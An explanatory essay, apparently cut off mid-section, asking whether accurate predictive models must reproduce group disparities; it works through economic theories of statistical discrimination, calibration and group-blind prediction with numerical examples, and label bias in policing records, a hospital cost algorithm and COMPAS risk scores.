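# Must an accurate predictor reproduce group disparities? Statistical discrimination, fairness theorems and language models

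## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Statistical discrimination means treating people differently by group because the decision-maker takes group membership as evidence about something they cannot observe directly. Economists developed the idea in the early 1970s to explain how employers with no prejudice might still treat two groups of workers differently. It has since entered the debate over machine learning, often as the claim that a model which predicts accurately from historical data must reproduce the group disparities in those data.

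Suppose an employer uses a model to rank several thousand applicants by predicted job performance. The model was trained on past hires' applications and the ratings their supervisors later gave them, and in those records men have higher ratings on average than women. An application contains a lot of information about a person, but never everything that matters for the job. Does an accurate model have to fill in the rest from the averages for men and women, and so rank women lower? The answer depends on which gap between men and women is meant, because accuracy has different implications for different gaps. The quick argument for yes uses "the gap" for several of them at once: the difference is in the data, an accurate model matches the data, and so removing the gap must make predictions worse.

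### Where the idea comes from

Economists wrote little about discrimination before the 1950s. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Gary Becker (1992) traced the economic theory of discrimination to his 1955 doctoral thesis and the book that followed in 1957. His "discrimination coefficient" lets the preferences of employers, workers and customers depend on race, sex and other personal characteristics. It describes taste-based discrimination, which means treating people differently by group out of dislike or preference, even at a cost to oneself. An employer who dislikes hiring Black workers will turn some away even though they are as productive as the white workers who get the jobs.

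This cost made the theory hard to reconcile with lasting inequality, because a rival without the distaste can hire the rejected workers and earn more. In a competitive market, unprejudiced employers should therefore take over and wage gaps should fade, an objection that *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) attributes to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Becker thought employees and customers were far more important than employers as sources of market discrimination, and he saw no general reason for competition to remove the discrimination that came from them.

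Edmund Phelps and Arrow explained discrimination without assuming that employers dislike any group. In Phelps's 1972 article, the employer cares only about productivity but sees it only through an imperfect test, and therefore gives some weight to the average of the applicant's group. The other founding text is Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination*, a 1971 Princeton working paper published in 1973. People usually cite the two together, but Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, point out that they trace inequality to different sources. Phelps starts from a difference between the groups that the theory doesn't explain, either in average productivity or in how well the test measures it. In Arrow's theory, the groups can start out identical. He assumes only that employers can see a worker's race for free, must pay to find out the worker's true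 productivity, and already have beliefs about how productive each group is. A low expectation can then discourage members of a group from acquiring skills, which makes the expectation accurate.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, narrowed Phelps's result by observing that his employer pays each worker what the evidence predicts, so two groups of equal average ability earn the same on average. They denied that this was economic discrimination, which they defined as a group's average pay being out of proportion to its average productivity. They also refused to read the theory as one about employers' mistakes, because an employer who persistently misjudged a group would lose money to competitors who judged it better. Later economists have been less confident that competition corrects such mistakes. Onuchic reviews a young literature on inaccurate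 statistical discrimination, which rests on false beliefs about how groups differ. Anyone who defends a disparity on grounds of accuracy must first rule out such beliefs.

People used records to make predictions long before they used machine learning. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report from a Computing Community Consortium workshop for computer scientists, economists and others, dates the statistical prediction of reoffending to the 1920s and automated credit scoring to the middle of the century. It identifies scale as one new feature. A recruiter's odd judgement affects only the few applicants that recruiter sees, but the same error in a screening model affects every applicant.

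*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) describes economists as asking why a profit-seeking employer would set a higher standard for one group, and fairness researchers as asking which standards would treat both groups fairly. A disparity in a fitted model's output can come from prejudice as well as from statistical inference. The model has no dislikes of its own, but the supervisors whose ratings it was trained on may have been prejudiced.

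### The terms, worked through on one example

A prediction here is the estimated chance that a person has some outcome, given the information the model has about that person. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. In the employer's case, the label is the supervisor's rating, while the outcome that matters is how well the person did the job. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. Individual evidence is information about one person other than group membership, such as a test score or a work record.

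Patty and Penn give a small numerical example on which the remaining terms are easy to see. Half of the men and half of the women who apply are qualified, so the base rates are equal. Everyone takes a test with two possible results, and the test separates the qualified from the unqualified better among men than among women. For 100 applicants of each sex the numbers come out like this:

| Applicants | Number | Of whom qualified | Accurate prediction |
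|---|---|---|---|
| Men who passed | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Women who passed | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Men who failed | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Women who failed | 50 | 20 | 40% |

These predictions are calibrated within groups. Among the men with a predicted 80 percent chance of being qualified, 80 percent are qualified, and the predicted and actual rates also match in every other row.

The employer gains 1 from a qualified hire and loses 2 from an unqualified one, so it hires only applicants whose chance of being qualified is at least two in three. It therefore hires the 50 men who passed and no women.

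Error rates group people by their actual outcome and measure how often the decision about them was wrong, whereas calibration groups people by prediction. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the decision-maker wrongly flags as having it. Of the 50 unqualified men, 10 get the job, so the rate is 20 percent for men; for women it is zero. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the decision-maker misses, which is 20 percent for men and 100 percent for women. Which error hurts the applicant depends on the setting. The textbook chapter *Classification* points out that in loan-default prediction the "positive" is usually the bad outcome, so a false positive denies someone a loan, whereas in hiring it gives someone a job.

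Three quantities in this example could all go by the name of disparity.

The average gap is the difference between two groups' average predictions. Here it is zero because the predictions for men and the predictions for women both average 50 percent.

The same-evidence gap is the difference between the predictions for two people with identical individual evidence but different groups. If a man and a woman both passed, the prediction is 80 percent for him and 60 percent for her. If both failed, the gap reverses, with 20 percent for him and 40 percent for her.

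The decision gap is the difference between two groups in the share selected, approved or flagged. Here the employer hires half of the men and none of the women, so the gap is 50 percentage points. If hiring an unqualified applicant and rejecting a qualified one were equally bad for the employer, the cutoff would fall to one half. The employer would then hire everyone who passed, and the decision gap would be zero with every prediction unchanged.

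"Accurate" also needs a definition. The share of correct guesses can be a poor measure. *Classification* gives the example of a forecast that nobody will die in traffic next year, which is right about almost everyone but useless for telling who is at risk. Under a stricter standard that suits the claim, a predictor is accurate if, for every combination of inputs, the predicted chance equals the share of people with those inputs who have the recorded outcome. Which predictions count as accurate therefore depends on the inputs and the label.

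### Four versions of the claim

With the terms in place, the sentence "an accurate model must reproduce group disparities" splits into four:

- (a) An accurate model must show an average gap.
- (b) An accurate model must show a same-evidence gap.
- (c) An accurate model must produce a decision gap.
- (d) An accurate model must keep the disparity going over time.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others, and they call for different evidence.

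The average-gap version is the most mathematical. A proof that average predictions have to follow base rates would support it, and one accurate predictor that gave equal averages to groups with unequal base rates would refute it. The harder dispute is over whether the label measures what it is meant to measure. If supervisors underrated women's work, the recorded base rates describe the ratings rather than the work itself, and a gap needed to predict the ratings accurately might be an error when judged against the work. Evidence about how supervisors arrived at the ratings is therefore also relevant.

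The natural way to test the same-evidence version is to compare the outcomes of men and women in the records whose applications match on everything the model uses apart from sex. If their outcomes were alike, a difference in their predictions is a mistake, whatever the group averages are. If their outcomes differed, ignoring sex loses some accuracy, and it matters how much is lost and whether more individual evidence, such as a work sample, would remove the difference. According to the CCC report, statistical discrimination may in principle shrink or vanish as information about the person improves. How far it does so has to be measured in each case.

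Predictions alone cannot settle the decision version, because a decision also depends on the cutoff, the number of places and how bad each kind of mistake is. Support for this version would grow if someone showed that every sensible rule using the best available predictions selects the groups at different rates, or that equal rates always mean the employer loses good hires. Support would weaken if someone found an equally accurate model that selected the groups more equally, or a different rule that did so with little loss. The CCC report gives some reason to look for these alternatives, because two algorithms with the same false positive and false negative rates can make their mistakes on very different people. The search is harder because some fairness criteria conflict when base rates differ.

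The version about time is the hardest to test. *Classification* notes that the standard mathematics of prediction leaves no room for a prediction to influence the outcome, and that this assumption often fails in reality. A forecast that a student will drop out may bring extra help that makes the forecast wrong. A forecast that an applicant will do badly may lead an employer to reject the applicant, who then loses the chance to learn on the job. To support this version, a study would have to show that the predictions make a disparity last or grow. A disparity that shrank while accurate predictions stayed in use would be evidence against it. Either finding requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model, which the CCC report warns is hard to get because many of the decisions might have been the same anyway. A good accuracy score ten years later would not help much, because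 if low expectations had held people back, the predictions would be correct but also part of the cause.

### Describing, explaining and justifying

Even a firm yes to one of the four versions would leave open what explains the disparity and whether it is justified. Patty and Penn discuss a case in which description, explanation and justification are easy to separate. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, found that in 2020 Chicago's traffic cameras ticketed households in majority-Black ZIP codes at more than three times the rate of households in majority-white ones. The cameras have no access to a driver's race. As the start of an explanation, Patty and Penn suggest that speed limits and driving conditions, which differ between neighbourhoods, arguably produce the difference. Whether the city is justified in continuing to ticket this way depends on facts that the cameras don't record, such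 as how much the city wants the revenue and the finding that Black Chicagoans were twice as likely as white Chicagoans to die in a traffic accident in 2017.

Arguments about algorithms easily slide between these steps. The economist Maximilian Kasy complains of "conceptual slippages" in the literature between statistical notions of bias, economic notions of profit and normative notions of fairness. The quick argument about the employer's model contains one, because it moves from a fact about the ratings to the suggestion that the ranking is acceptable, or at least nobody's fault, without any premise about fairness or fault.

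The economic theories do not supply that premise. Onuchic grants that a cynical reader may take Phelps's account to mean that discrimination is unfortunate but efficient, and that fighting it is pointless. Such a reader treats the test as fixed, although an employer can often choose a better one. This reading fits Arrow's account even less well, because there the unequal outcome is itself inefficient and results from a failure to coordinate on a better one. The theories explain little about why employers attend to race or sex in particular. Onuchic also cites the sociologist András Tilcsik's worry that teaching statistical discrimination as an explanation can lead people to regard stereotyping as useful and acceptable.

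Proving that a mechanism explains a disparity takes more than showing that it is plausible. Aigner and Cain worked through several statistical models and still concluded that such theories probably do not account for most labour market discrimination. An inference can also be accurate but unlawful. Patty and Penn describe US federal employment law as allowing employers to hire on the basis of education but not gender, even where both correlate with skill.

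## What accuracy by itself requires

The weight an accurate predictor must give to group averages depends on the quality of its other evidence. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, introduced the idea with a traveller in a strange town who has a rule of never eating at the hotel. The rule is rational if finding out about the town's restaurants takes enough effort and the hotel is worse at least half the time, even though the hotel would sometimes have been the better choice. An employer is in a similar position but also has a test score, and Phelps's model shows how much weight to give the score and how much to give the group average.

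### The best prediction from an imperfect test

Suppose ability in a group follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and variance v (the square of the standard deviation, or SD). The employer cannot see a person's ability q, only a test score s, which equals q plus noise that averages zero and is independent of q. The employer wants the prediction of q with the smallest mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and actual ability.

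Start with straight-line rules. The slope of the best line is the covariance of ability and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the noise is unrelated to ability, the covariance is just v, while the variance of the score is v plus the variance of the noise. So the slope is

r = v / (v + noise variance)

which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. Test theory calls this the reliability of the test. The best line also has to pass through the group's average, since scores and abilities both average m. That gives

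prediction = m + r(s − m) = (1 − r)m + rs

and with normal distributions no curved rule can beat it. If the test is perfect, r is 1 and the group mean drops out. If the test is worthless, r is 0 and everyone gets the group mean.

Suppose ability averages 100 in group A and 90 in group B, with an SD of 10 in both, and the test's noise also has an SD of 10, so r is 0.5. One person from each group scores 110. The A applicant is 10 points above the A average, and on average half of that excess is luck, so the prediction is 105. The B applicant is 20 points above the B average, and removing half of that excess gives a prediction of 100. The same-evidence gap is 5 points.

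With a better test, whose noise has an SD of 5, r is 0.8. The same two applicants get predictions of 108 and 106, so the same-evidence gap falls to 2. The average gap is still 10, because the noise cancels out within each group and predictions average 100 in group A and 90 in group B under either test. In general, the same-evidence gap is (1 − r) times the difference in group means, and the average gap is the whole difference.

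The same arithmetic produces different average predictions for people of equal ability. Among people whose true ability is 100, predictions from the noisier test average 100 for group A and 95 for group B. Aigner and Cain's definition of economic discrimination did not cover this inequality, but they called it "profoundly disturbing". They took some comfort in the idea that it should shrink as employers learn more about their workers. Phelps ended his article by remarking that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

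### Why average predictions follow the record

The average gap also stays constant for distributions other than bell curves, because any predictor that is calibrated within groups has an average gap equal to the gap in recorded outcomes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, sort people into bins, one for each predicted chance. Calibration then means that if a bin with prediction p contains n women, p × n of them have the outcome. Summed over all the bins, the predictions for women therefore equal the number of women with the outcome. Dividing both by the number of women shows that their average prediction equals their base rate. The same holds for men, so the gap between the two groups' average predictions equals the gap between their base rates.

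For example, suppose a model gives 40 of 100 men a 70 percent chance and the other 60 a 20 percent chance. If it is calibrated, 28 + 12 = 40 of the men have the outcome, and their predictions average 40 percent. If it gives 10 of 100 women a 70 percent chance and the other 90 a 20 percent chance, then 7 + 18 = 25 of the women have the outcome, and their predictions average 25 percent. The gap between men and women is 15 points in both the predictions and the outcomes. The same argument applies to ability scores, with the average ability in each bin replacing the share of people who have the outcome.

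An accurate model should be calibrated because correcting miscalibration reduces error. Suppose a model assigns a 30 percent chance of an outcome to some women, and 40 percent of them turn out to have it. Raising the prediction for those women to 40 percent would lower their mean squared error by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A model that is miscalibrated for a group can therefore always be improved, so long as its inputs identify the group's members. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) states more generally that minimising any proper loss, an error measure on which reporting the true probability does best, leads to a calibrated predictor. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that the best predictor from the features and the group together is calibrated within groups. They also show that, under squared error, a less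 accurate predictor's average miscalibration is at most four times the square root of its error in excess of the best predictor's.

Average-gap parity increases error when the groups' average recorded outcomes differ, and under squared error the increase is easy to calculate. A predictor's mean squared error exceeds the best predictor's by the average squared difference between their predictions. In the example with means of 100 and 90 and equal-sized groups, closing the average gap adds at least 25 to the mean squared error, which is the increase from lowering every A prediction by 5 points and raising every B prediction by 5. The lowest achievable error then rises from 50 to 75 with the noisier test and from 20 to 45 with the better one. Shifting the predictions by only 1 point each narrows the gap from 10 to 8 and adds only 1 to the error. A model very close to the best possible accuracy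 must therefore show an average gap, but a model that is merely good can have a somewhat smaller one.

Calibration determines the average gap and very little else. Liu and colleagues note that predicting the group average for every member of a group is perfectly calibrated. In the running example, that rule gives every A applicant 100 and every B applicant 90, so the same-evidence gap is 10 regardless of test scores. The best predictor with the better test has the same average gap, but its same-evidence gap is only 2. Showing that scores are calibrated therefore doesn't show that accuracy requires a large same-evidence gap. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe how a bank could exploit this deliberately by estimating default risk from an applicant's neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants default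 at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. They compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of withholding loans by area. A designer can also cause the same problem unintentionally by leaving out a useful predictor.

Calibration also depends on which groups are checked. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group, because for any other predictor one can define a group of exactly the people it gets wrong. A model that is calibrated for men and for women may be badly miscalibrated for women over fifty. The proof also concerns recorded outcomes, whether or not they measure the right thing.

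An employer with false beliefs about the groups fails the calibration test. Suppose ability averages 100 in both groups but the employer believes that B averages 90. With the noisier test, predictions for B applicants average 95, so the average predictions for two identical groups differ by 5, and B hires turn out better on average than predicted. With the better test the gap is 2. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, show that more information is guaranteed to narrow gaps caused by false beliefs only under stringent conditions. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, half the workers in each of two groups are productive. A productive worker produces 1 and the rest produce nothing. Firms overrate both groups, believing that 70 percent of the first and 60 percent of the second are productive. With no other information,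 they pay averages of 0.7 and 0.6. If firms then learn exactly who is productive in the first group only, its average pay falls to 0.5. The first group now earns less than the second, even though firms have better information about it and started with a higher opinion of it, because the information corrected a mistake in its favour.

### What it costs to leave the group out

A group-blind predictor does not receive group membership as an input. In the running example it sees only the score, so it gives the two applicants who scored 110 the same prediction, and the same-evidence gap is always zero.

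Pool the two groups, in equal numbers. Average ability is now 95, and the variance of ability is 125: the 100 within each group plus 25 because each group's mean lies 5 points from 95. With the noisier test, the best straight line through the pooled data has a slope of 125/225, or about 0.56. Everyone who scores 110 gets a prediction of 103.3, between the 105 and 100 that they would get from a predictor that knew their groups. Predictions average 97.8 in group A and 92.2 in group B, so the average gap is 5.6 where the real difference is 10. The mean squared error rises from 50 to 55.6. (A slightly curved rule can beat the straight line here, but by very little.)

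| Noise SD | r | Same-evidence gap, group-aware | Average gap, group-aware | Squared error, group-aware | Average gap, blind | Squared error, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 5.6 | 55.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 8.3 | 20.8 |

As the test improves, blindness gets cheaper, but the blind predictor's average gap gets wider. This looks odd at first.

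Blindness to group reduces accuracy less with the better test because the loss depends on the same-evidence gap. Liu and colleagues show that, under squared error, the added error is the variance between the predictions that people with the same features would have received if the predictor had known their groups, averaged over everyone. With the noisier test, those predictions are 5 points apart at every score. Where the groups are equally common, the best single prediction is halfway between the two and misses each by 2.5 points, which adds 6.25 to the squared error. Where one group is more common, the best single prediction is closer to that group's, and the average added error is smaller. Overall, the added error is about 5.6. With the better test, the predictions are only 2 points apart, so the added error cannot exceed 1 and is about 0.8. With two groups, the added error is never more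 than a quarter of the squared same-evidence gap.

The average gap widens for a different reason. A blind predictor can reflect the difference between the groups only through their scores, which average 10 points apart under any of these tests. With a poor test, the predictor gives the score little weight and pulls everyone's prediction towards 95, which hides much of the difference. With the better test, the slope rises from 0.56 to 0.83, so the average gap in predictions grows from 5.6 to 8.3 points. Someone who monitored only that gap might conclude that the better test had made the system less fair, even though the systematic errors had shrunk. The blind predictor underrates group A and overrates group B by 2.2 points on average with the noisier test, and by 0.8 with the better one.

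The blind predictor doesn't entirely ignore group averages either. Its slope with the noisier test is 0.56, while the right slope within each group is 0.5. Its slope is steeper because high scorers are more likely to come from group A, so the score is partly a proxy for group membership.

Which group gains when a predictor ignores group membership depends on what it predicts. In hiring, an overestimate helps the applicant, so here it would favour group B. In crime prediction, an overestimate of risk harms the person being assessed. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women usually go on to commit violent crimes less often than men with comparable records. A gender-neutral score can therefore systematically overstate women's risk and encourage harsher treatment of them. Some places, including Wisconsin, have adopted gender-specific tools for this reason. Only empirical evidence can show what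 happens in practice when employers gain or lose information about applicants.

### Identical groups, unequal evidence

So far the groups have differed in average ability. Aigner and Cain were more interested in groups with the same distribution of ability but a noisier test for one of them. Suppose ability averages 100 with an SD of 10 in both groups, and r is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The average gap is zero, but the same-evidence gap changes sign, as in the example from Patty and Penn. Because the test is noisier for group B, predictions for its applicants are closer to the average. A score of 110 leads to a prediction of 108 in group A and 105 in group B, while a score of 90 leads to 92 and 95.

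Now suppose the employer hires everyone with a predicted ability of at least 112. Predictions have an SD of 8.9 in group A and 7.1 in group B (the SD of ability times the square root of r), so fewer B applicants have predictions that high. The employer hires about 9.0 percent of group A and 4.5 percent of group B, although 11.5 percent of each group has an ability of 112 or more. The employer applies the same rule to everyone and has no false beliefs, but an A applicant needs a score of 115 to be hired and a B applicant needs 124.

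Aigner and Cain took the idea from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike and illustrated it with an extreme case in which the test is perfect for white workers and worthless for Black workers. If hiring costs mean an average worker isn't worth the risk, employers hire half the white workers and none of the Black workers. Aigner and Cain thought the model suited college admissions better than the labour market.

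Which group is hired at a higher rate depends on how selective the employer is. At a cut-off of 100, the employer hires half of each group. At 88, it hires 95.5 percent of group B, whose evidence is noisier, and 91.0 percent of group A. At 120, it hires about 1.3 percent of group A and 0.2 percent of group B, a ratio of more than five to one. Fang and Moro describe a model by Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch in which the chance that the group with clearer evidence fills every place approaches certainty as the number of applicants per place grows. Unequal evidence should therefore matter most for elite jobs and selective universities.

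Making the predictor blind to group reverses the hiring gap here and raises the mean squared error from 35 to 38.5. With equal-sized groups, the best straight line has a slope of 0.62, so the cut-off of 112 corresponds to a score of 119.5 for everyone. More B applicants exceed it because noise spreads out their scores more, and the employer hires about 4.1 percent of group A and 8.4 percent of group B.

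A correct account of one selection stage may still mislead readers about the whole process. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) studies a signalling model in which a decision-maker approves fewer members of the group with less informative signals, as Aigner and Cain would expect. But if she has only one application slot and chooses which group to invite, she can prefer the group she approves less often.

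Unequal evidence can also affect pay without any cut-off, if the employer dislikes uncertainty. In the example, the variance of ability that remains after the employer sees the score is 20 in group A and 50 in group B. Aigner and Cain let the employer subtract an amount proportional to that variance from each worker's pay. B workers then earn less on average than equally able A workers, although the average predictions are the same. Aigner and Cain doubted that this explained much, because large firms can absorb an occasional bad hire, the employers who mind risk least will bid up the wages of B workers, and a large discount should create a market for better tests. They also judged pay gaps between Black and white workers with the same schooling, perhaps 10 to 30 percent, too big to be compensation for risk.

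Which group has the noisier evidence is an empirical question. In Phelps's main case with unequal slopes, the test score predicted ability better for Black applicants because he assumed that their abilities varied more, though he also allowed for the opposite. Aigner and Cain found the opposite more plausible and cited evidence that the SAT, a US college admissions test, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. But their version implies that among low scorers, the disadvantaged group should be paid more than the other group at the same score, and they knew of no pay data that showed this. Noisier evidence alone is a poor explanation for a gap in actual records that favors the same group at every score level.

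### When group membership adds nothing

If people with the same individual evidence have the outcome at the same rate in both groups, whatever that evidence is, then knowing someone's group cannot improve a prediction, and an accurate predictor's same-evidence gap is zero. In Phelps's model, this condition holds only if the test is equally reliable for both groups and either the groups have the same mean or the test is perfect.

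Other kinds of evidence can meet the condition even when group averages differ, so an accurate model can have a large average gap and no same-evidence gap. Suppose a salesperson's yearly sales come to 10 units for each year of experience, plus luck that is unrelated to group. The employer has exact records of experience, which averages eight years in group A and six in group B. Average predictions are 80 and 60, a gap of 20 units, but two people with seven years each get a prediction of 70 whatever their group. Experience accounts for the whole gap in sales, whereas a test score is an imperfect measure of the ability in which the groups differ.

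Kleinberg and colleagues build this condition into their model by assuming that the group carries no further information once the features are known. They say this assumption loses no generality, because the features might identify the group completely. If every woman's application mentions a women's college and no man's does, adding sex as an input changes nothing only because the model already has it. No man and woman in such data share the same evidence, so nobody can directly observe a gap between men and women with the same evidence.

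Liu and colleagues used census data on 48,842 people to test how much the group variable matters when predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. With all 14 features, including gender and race, the scores were calibrated for both attributes. Without the group variable they were only slightly less calibrated, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range, though overlap is a fairly loose standard. The result alone doesn't show whether the remaining features accounted for the difference in income, as experience does for the salespeople, or let the model infer group membership.

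## Checking that the record measures the right thing

A calibrated model's average predictions differ between groups by as much as the recorded outcomes do, so any recording error that differs by group carries over into the predictions. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) use "label bias" to mean a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the outcome that matters, and they think it affects virtually every prediction algorithm in use. Anyone who defends a disparity as accurate should ask what the label records, who recorded it, whose outcomes are missing, and whether the errors are larger for one group.

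### How an accurate model can report a false gap

Suppose 20 percent of people in each of two groups, A and B, commit an offence within two years. Police catch 60 percent of the offenders in group A, where they patrol heavily, and 30 percent in group B, and they never arrest an innocent person. The recorded rearrest rate is then 12 percent in A and 6 percent in B. A predictor given only each person's group is most accurate if it predicts a 12 percent chance of rearrest for everyone in A and 6 percent for everyone in B. These predictions are perfectly calibrated within groups. The average gap and the same-evidence gap are both 6 percentage points, although the two groups offend at the same rate.

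The usual tests of a model would not detect the problem. Fresh test records contain the same error, and a larger sample would only make the estimates of the 12 and the 6 more precise.

With equal-sized groups, giving everyone a prediction of 9 percent would add 0.0009 to the mean squared error for rearrest. It would also subtract 0.0009 from the mean squared error for offending, so the change that looks like a sacrifice of accuracy is a small improvement on the outcome that matters. But the same arrest records could have come from quite different facts:

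| True offending, A | True offending, B | Share caught, A | Share caught, B | Recorded, A | Recorded, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| 20% | 15% | 60% | 40% | 12% | 6% |
| 20% | 10% | 60% | 60% | 12% | 6% |

If police catch 60 percent of offenders in both groups, the difference in offending is real, and predicting 9 percent for everyone raises the squared error for offending by 0.0021. Arrest records alone cannot show which row of the table is true, so a separate measurement of offending or detection is needed.

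Researchers can sometimes check a record against an independent measure of the same behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a study by Katherine Beckett and others, who used surveys and ethnographic observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle. The police were more likely to arrest Black people who delivered drugs than white people who did, because they concentrated on certain areas. Another team used the movement of mobile phones to estimate how much people were speeding, and found that rates of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for it. The employer with the supervisors' ratings could compare them with a work sample marked by someone who does not know the worker's sex.

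### Health costs as a label for health needs

Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and label, as well as the patients' later medical records, whereas outside researchers usually see only the outputs.

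The sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, without using race. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

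Both findings can hold because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. They conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

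Here the wrong label made a real gap look too small, whereas in the policing example it created a gap between equal groups. Black patients averaged 1.90 active conditions and white patients 1.20, a difference of 58 percent, but their average costs differed by only 12 percent. Their average scores were almost the same, at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for white patients. An auditor who compared only the average scores might have concluded that the algorithm slightly favoured Black patients.

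Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race. The models differed only in the label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. For the 3 percent of patients with the highest predictions under each model, the results on held-out data were:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of these patients who are Black |
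|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The model became better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so whether the change made it less accurate depends on which patients the hospital wants to find.

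The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, but a working model has to predict them, so the 26.7 percent in the table is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

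Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, and the figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the label with an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

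The number of chronic conditions on record also depends on the health system, because a doctor has to diagnose each one. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94, so the count may understate their illness too. Several labels can be compared without much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method for choosing the least distorted label, and tests it on this problem with 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data.

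A designer who has only the flawed label may do better with fewer inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data released by Obermeyer and colleagues. One model used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. Past costs help predict future costs partly because they identify people who get more care for the same illness.

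Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that leaving out an input reduces the squared error for the true outcome whenever two conditions hold. The model's prediction is linear in that input, and, among people who are alike on the other inputs, higher values of it go with a higher recorded outcome but a lower true outcome, or the reverse. When the record differs from the truth only by independent random noise, extra inputs generally help. The designer therefore needs to know how the errors in the record arose as well as how large they are.

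### Rearrest as a label for reoffending

In the United States, risk scores help courts decide whom to release before trial and parole boards decide whom to release from prison. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, study COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. They argue that courts and parole boards want to know whether someone will commit a violent crime. But COMPAS's developers built its recidivism scale to predict any new misdemeanour or felony within two years, and the available data show arrests rather than offences. Arrests for violent crimes are rarer, so designers who use that more relevant label have less data to train on.

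The evidence that arrests misrepresent offending is strongest for drugs. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey figures in which Black people make up about 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of drug arrests. They also cite a report that police arrest Black people for possessing marijuana at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups are equally likely to use it.

Their own analysis starts from the COMPAS scores that ProPublica obtained, and compares Black defendants with others who have the same recorded traits. They do this in three ways. A weighting method gives more or less weight to each person until the two groups have the same mix of traits. If Black defendants are younger on average, for instance, young Black defendants count for less. A matching method pairs similar people and discards those without a good match. A causal forest, a machine-learning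 method, sorts defendants into many small sets with similar traits and compares the groups within each set. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that race causes Black defendants' scores to be 12 to 19 percent higher. (The estimates themselves are coefficients between 0.124 and 0.190. If the outcome was a yes-or-no rating of high risk, as the description of the methods suggests, these are differences in percentage points.)

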